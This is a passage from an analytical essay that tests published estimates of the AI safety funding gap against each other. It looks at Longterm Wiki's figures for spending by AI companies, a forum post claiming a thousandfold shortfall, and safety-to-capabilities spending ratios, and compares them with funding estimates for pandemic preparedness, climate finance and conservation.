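Checking whether a source has an interest in the figure comes last because an interested source can still be right. For example, Coefficient Giving wants more donors to join it, and says it can typically offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's marginal AI safety grants. It may well be right, because it sees proposals that nobody else does. But outsiders can't check the claim because they can't see its assessments.

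### Longterm Wiki's figures

Longterm Wiki is an experimental reference site about long-term risks, mostly from AI. Language models write all its pages, and its creator warns that a percentage without a citation may well be a guess by Claude. The site is therefore useful for practicing the checks, but it is poor evidence about spending.

The source gives four estimates of current annual safety spending: about $100 million, $150–400 million, $500 million, and $700 million to $1.25 billion. It recommends $2–5 billion a year, so the annual gap could be anywhere from $750 million to $4.9 billion, depending on which figures a reader combines.

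The lowest figure, $100 million, is close to the 2024 total for the main strict-safety funders. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, a total of about $81 million before smaller sources. But Open Philanthropy, under its new name, later reported $168 million for the same year, so $100 million was probably too low even for philanthropy alone.

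The higher figures are easier to reach if they include AI companies. The site's page *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* gives these estimates for 2025:

| Company | Yearly costs | Share for safety | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $14 billion | 1–3% | $200–400 million |
| Anthropic | $7–10 billion | 5–8% | $400–700 million |
| Google DeepMind | $8–12 billion | 3–5% | $300–600 million |

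According to a footnote, the shares for Anthropic and its competitors are the author's estimates, based on Anthropic's public statements about its safety team. The share for Google DeepMind has no citation. The last column therefore appears to multiply one guess by another, and its ranges show how much the guesses vary, which doesn't measure how wrong they might be.

The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind add up to $0.9–1.7 billion, but the same page links to another whose summary puts global safety spending at $500 million to $1 billion. The site's highest range, $700 million to $1.25 billion, equals the figures for only OpenAI and Anthropic plus $100–150 million of outside money. Including Google DeepMind would raise it to $1.0–1.85 billion.

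A quick way to test the figure is to convert it into staff. At $600,000 each, $400–700 million would pay for roughly 670 to 1,170 safety staff at Anthropic, or 27–47% of the 2,500 employees the page lists for the company. That seems far too many. Computing could account for much of the money, but the page lists computing and staff separately from safety and doesn't explain how it divides a safety researcher's salary or experiments among the three. Adding a share of the computing and staff lines to the safety line could therefore count the same money twice.

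*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* at least explains how it calculated its earlier estimate. It multiplies the guessed size of each safety team by about twice the typical salary, which gives $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture, with a range of $19–54 million. The wiki's total for three companies is 28 to 53 times as large. Fast hiring explains some of the difference, and the older method probably leaves out most of the companies' spending on computing. Neither total should go into a 2026 baseline.

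Anthropic has since estimated that 6% of its research computing goes to safety. This only weakly supports the wiki's 5–8%, which is a share of all costs. If research takes 60–73% of Anthropic's computing, safety's share of the whole computing bill is 3.6–4.4%, not counting salaries.

The headcounts also have a scope problem. The wiki takes them from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, where a commenter from CFI, a research centre, objects that the list credits it with 25 full-time staff when perhaps a quarter of them work on governing the most advanced AI. At $400,000 each, counting only that quarter would reduce the figure for this one centre from $10 million to $2.5 million. The commenter also points out that the list includes Google DeepMind but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

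The wiki page linked for the recommended $2–5 billion starts from budgets of $1 billion to over $50 billion a year and describes what each could accomplish. This is a reasonable exercise, but an estimate of need starts from an outcome and works out the budget it requires. The recommendation falls within the $2–6 billion that the field might be able to use in 2030, and its support has to come from that estimate rather than from the wiki.

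The wiki may have a conflict of interest. It relies heavily on Claude, which Anthropic makes, and concludes that Anthropic spends three to five times as much on safety per dollar of revenue as OpenAI does. There is no evidence that this guess is biased, and Anthropic may spend more. But a human Anthropic employee who wrote the same page would have to disclose the connection.

Parts of the page are still useful. It is right that no leading AI company publishes a detailed split between safety and capabilities spending, and it warns that its figures reflect mid-2025 and that companies define safety differently. Those warnings are more useful than its quality score of 53. Software on one copy of the site suggests raising that score to 87 because of the page's structure, which doesn't show whether its numbers are right.

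### The claim of a thousandfold shortage

The October 2025 forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000) gets its gap figure from a single division. It divides the US need it derives from Jones, $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, by "just over $100m" of global spending in 2024, and concludes that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more.

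The post gives no source for the $100 million. It may come from a count like the one that totals $81 million, but *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also contains a rougher list that totals $189 million. That list includes $30 million from AI companies and $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, though the list's compiler doubted the institute would spend its share. The funders' own figures for 2024 give about $240 million. The table shows how the multiple changes when the spending figure changes and the need stays the same.

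| Spending figure | Amount | Need divided by spending |
|---|---|---|
| The post's figure for 2024 | $100 million | 2,900–15,000 |
| Three funders' own figures for 2024 | $240 million | 1,200–6,250 |
| Philanthropy in 2026 | $1.1–1.85 billion | 160–1,400 |

So the headline survives a better count for 2024. By 2026 it holds only near the top of the range, even without company spending.

The estimate of need is the less reliable part of the gap figure, because it is based on Jones's estimate, which undercounts the cost. When the cost is counted in full, even the steeper curve's $106 billion a year is only 57 to 96 times the 2026 philanthropic figures. The need and funding figures also measure different things, because Jones's "spending" can include lost growth, which a list of grants leaves out.

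The post's range excludes zero, although a third of Jones's own simulations gave zero. The post also doesn't list what the money would buy. At $600,000 each, $290 billion would pay for about 480,000 researchers, while the training programme MATS takes around 100 people per cohort.

The post's pseudonymous author openly wants policymakers to act on AI risk. In the comments, the author explains that counting only American lives over a limited period may make the case more convincing to people "who have access to policy levers". That is a fair reason to publicise a standard cost-benefit calculation, but it is also a reason to check the calculation before repeating it. The author, who wrote the post with the help of AI, doesn't seem to have done so.

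A more modest conclusion still holds. Spending in 2024 was tiny compared with even 1% of US GDP, and a high enough risk, or good returns on the first few billion dollars, would justify spending much more.

### Ten thousand to one

People who argue for more funding also often compare spending on AI safety with spending on AI capabilities. A common version puts the ratio at 1 to 10,000. The ratio usually appears without the two amounts behind it, so checking it requires estimating both amounts and recalculating.

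US capital spending on AI should exceed $600 billion in 2026, according to analysts' forecasts in Fortune (2026). A ratio of 10,000 would then leave $60 million for safety, which is less than three funders gave in 2023. Other pairs of figures give very different answers:

| Capabilities side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of all AI spending in 2026, $2.7 trillion | Philanthropy in 2026, $1.1–1.85 billion | 1,460–2,450 |
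| Corporate investment in 2025, $582 billion | Philanthropy in 2025, $566 million | About 1,030 |
| US capital spending in 2026, $600 billion | Philanthropy in 2026 | 320–550 |
| The same | Philanthropy plus Anthropic's safety computing | 230–340 |
| The rest of Anthropic's research computing | Its safety computing | About 16 |

Each of these pairs is imperfect. Capital spending pays for data centres used to answer customers' questions as well as to train new models, so the top rows overstate the effort to make AI more capable. The bottom row covers only one week at one company and relies on that company's own labels.

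Older ratios have similar problems. *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* quotes a February 2017 answer that AI research received about 100 times as much funding as safety research. Safety spending that year was about $9 million, which would imply only $900 million for all AI research. Private AI investment in Asia alone was roughly €10 billion the year before. Investment isn't the same as research, but the ratio of 100 was probably too low if the $9 million figure was right.

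Longterm Wiki puts AI investment at 100 to 600 times safety spending. Another summary, linked from *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, says that leading companies could invest $100–300 billion before "transformative AI" arrives. Dividing that by annual safety spending of $500 million to $1 billion gives exactly 100 to 600. If the ratio was calculated this way, it compares several years of investment with one year of safety spending.

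Every version of the ratio shows that the world spends far more on building AI than on strict safety. That claim can be repeated with confidence, but not the specific figure of 10,000, at least for 2026. Even a correct ratio wouldn't show how much funding safety needs, and neither does the comparison to climate giving.

### Tables of yearly targets

A table with separate 2030 targets for research, public engagement, international cooperation and regulation would be much more useful than a ratio. There doesn't seem to be a published one with a stated method. Readers can test such a table by dividing each target by a unit cost. The targets below are invented, and the unit costs come from the example programmes.

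| Invented 2030 target | Unit cost | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Research, $10 billion | $48–70 million per laboratory | 143–208 laboratories |
| Public engagement, $1 billion | $32 per pupil | 31 million pupils |
| International cooperation, $1 billion | $256 million per verification agency | About four agencies |
| Regulation, $3 billion | $400,000 per official | 7,500 officials |

The cooperation row looks wrong, because the world needs at most one agency to verify a given treaty. The money might be for something else, such as helping poorer countries build AI systems, but then the row should be labelled that way. The regulation row would pay for more than twice as many people as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs. That might be defensible for the whole world, but surely not for one country with ten large developers.

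A table is suspect when its rows keep the same proportions as the total grows. If research gets exactly ten times as much as engagement in 2027, 2028 and 2030, the author has probably divided up a total instead of estimating what the work would cost. Round numbers alone aren't a bad sign, because an honest estimator should round.

### What happened to estimates in other fields

In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would take $31.1 billion a year, with about $26.4 billion for work inside low- and middle-income countries and $4.7 billion for international work. They subtracted what governments and donors could be expected to provide, which left a gap of $10.5 billion a year in international funding.

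This estimate does well on several of the checks. It defines who needs the money, gives both the total need and the current funding, and counts domestic budgets. Current funding is still hard to measure, because a laboratory that looks for new viruses also does routine testing, and a health ministry may not record spending on the two separately. An expert panel that reported to the G20, a group of large economies, had asked for an extra $15 billion a year only nine months earlier.

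Governments then set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help fill the gap. By the end of 2024 it had attracted pledges of about $3 billion in total, less than a third of one year's gap. Such money can also come through other channels, so the shortfall may be smaller than this suggests. But the estimate still didn't bring in most of the money, even though two of the world's best-known institutions had endorsed it soon after a pandemic that killed millions of people.

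The dispute over climate finance was about what to count. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, from public and private sources. They didn't agree on how to count loans, or projects that only partly concern the climate. The OECD counted $83.3 billion for 2020, while Oxfam put the true value of that year's money at $21–24.5 billion. By the OECD's count, the total first passed the target in 2022, at $115.9 billion.

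Both counts can come from the same records. Suppose a bank lends a country $100 million at low interest for a new port, and 40% of the work protects the port from rising seas. Counting the whole loan gives $100 million. If the low interest rate saves the country $30 million, counting only that saving gives $30 million, and counting only the 40% of the saving that relates to climate gives $12 million.

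The dispute over what counts as climate finance began years before the deadline. When the OECD counted $62 billion for 2014, India's finance ministry replied that the only solid number was $2.2 billion, the amount that dedicated climate funds had actually paid out. An AI safety target would lead to the same argument over computing pledges like Nvidia's, matched donations and grants spread over several years. Rules for what counts would be much easier to agree on before anyone has a target they can claim credit for meeting.

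Expected private money deserves particular suspicion. Development banks once promised to turn "billions to trillions", which implied up to $1,000 of private finance for each public dollar. Independent assessments found that they attracted less than one dollar for each public dollar. Coefficient Giving claims only that a dollar from a new donor can unlock about a dollar from its main funder when a grantee wants to limit its dependence on any one source. Even so, an estimator should not add the main funder's dollar to expected spending until it arrives.

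Outsiders can partly reproduce one estimate of a funding gap in nature conservation. Countries have agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and oceans by 2030, and Mongabay's *Study warns of major funding gap for 30x30 biodiversity goal* (2025) reports that developing countries will need about $6 billion a year in international funding for this by then. They received just over $1.1 billion in 2024, and funding had grown by about 150% in ten years, or 9.6% a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $1.9 billion, leaving a gap of $4.1 billion, close to the study's figure of $4 billion.

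Unlike most published figures for AI safety, the estimate has a stated goal and a growth assumption that anyone can replace, and it doesn't simply subtract 2024 funding from the 2030 need, which would have given a gap of $4.9 billion. Getting the same answer still doesn't prove that $6 billion is the right need.

The fields these records cover differ from AI safety in important ways. Countries know how to run a nature reserve or a disease laboratory and have decades of cost data, while some of the work AI safety needs doesn't exist yet. Climate donors had also made a formal promise that others could hold them to, which AI safety lacks.

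### When a rough figure is good enough

Defenders of rough estimates can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that donors don't need to know the gap to the nearest million to decide whether to give more. If every plausible value supports the same decision, arguing over which is best only delays it.

This works for the conservation estimate. If the need is a third lower than reported, at $4 billion, and funding grows 50% faster, at 14.4% a year, funding would reach about $2.5 billion in 2030 and the gap would still be $1.5 billion. A donor considering another $10 million can stop checking there, but a government that wants to close the whole gap would need to keep checking.

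Break-even analysis uses the same idea, working backwards from a cost to the benefit that would justify it. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026) describes a study from the research institute RAND that does this for a major US investment in making AI trustworthy, under varied assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

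Testing a conclusion against a range of plausible values doesn't show that it is reliable if those values are too similar. On Jones's curve, preventing one expected death worldwide costs $1.1 million if the risk of extinction is 1%, but $11 million if the risk is 0.1%. The higher figure is more than US regulators would pay, so the spending is no longer worthwhile by their standard. Many forecasters would consider either risk plausible, so someone who varies every assumption except the risk will wrongly conclude that the result holds across all plausible values.

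Estimates can also agree because they share a mistake. Ten articles that multiply GDP by Jones's percentages will all report an enormous gap, and all depend on how the draft counts costs. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ, for instance when a costing of programmes and a model of risk both show a shortage.

Even if the gap is certainly positive, AI safety may not be the best use of the money. For a donor choosing between AI safety and global health, the shape of the returns curve matters far more than the size of the gap. The commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* who preferred global health programmes says charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. At a 1% risk, Jones's curve implies that AI safety costs about 220 times as much per life as those charities, while the curve with better early returns implies about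 four times as much.

The remaining disagreement is often about the goal. For international cooperation in 2030, the calculation ranges from a surplus of $50 million to a shortage of $400 million, so the range alone doesn't show a donor with $10 million whether more funding is needed. The surplus appears only if countries never create an agency to verify an AI treaty. With an agency, the need is about $260 million, and even the highest projected spending, $60 million, leaves a shortage of $200 million. The donor would therefore learn more from asking whether governments are likely to agree to such an agency than from another estimate of the budget.
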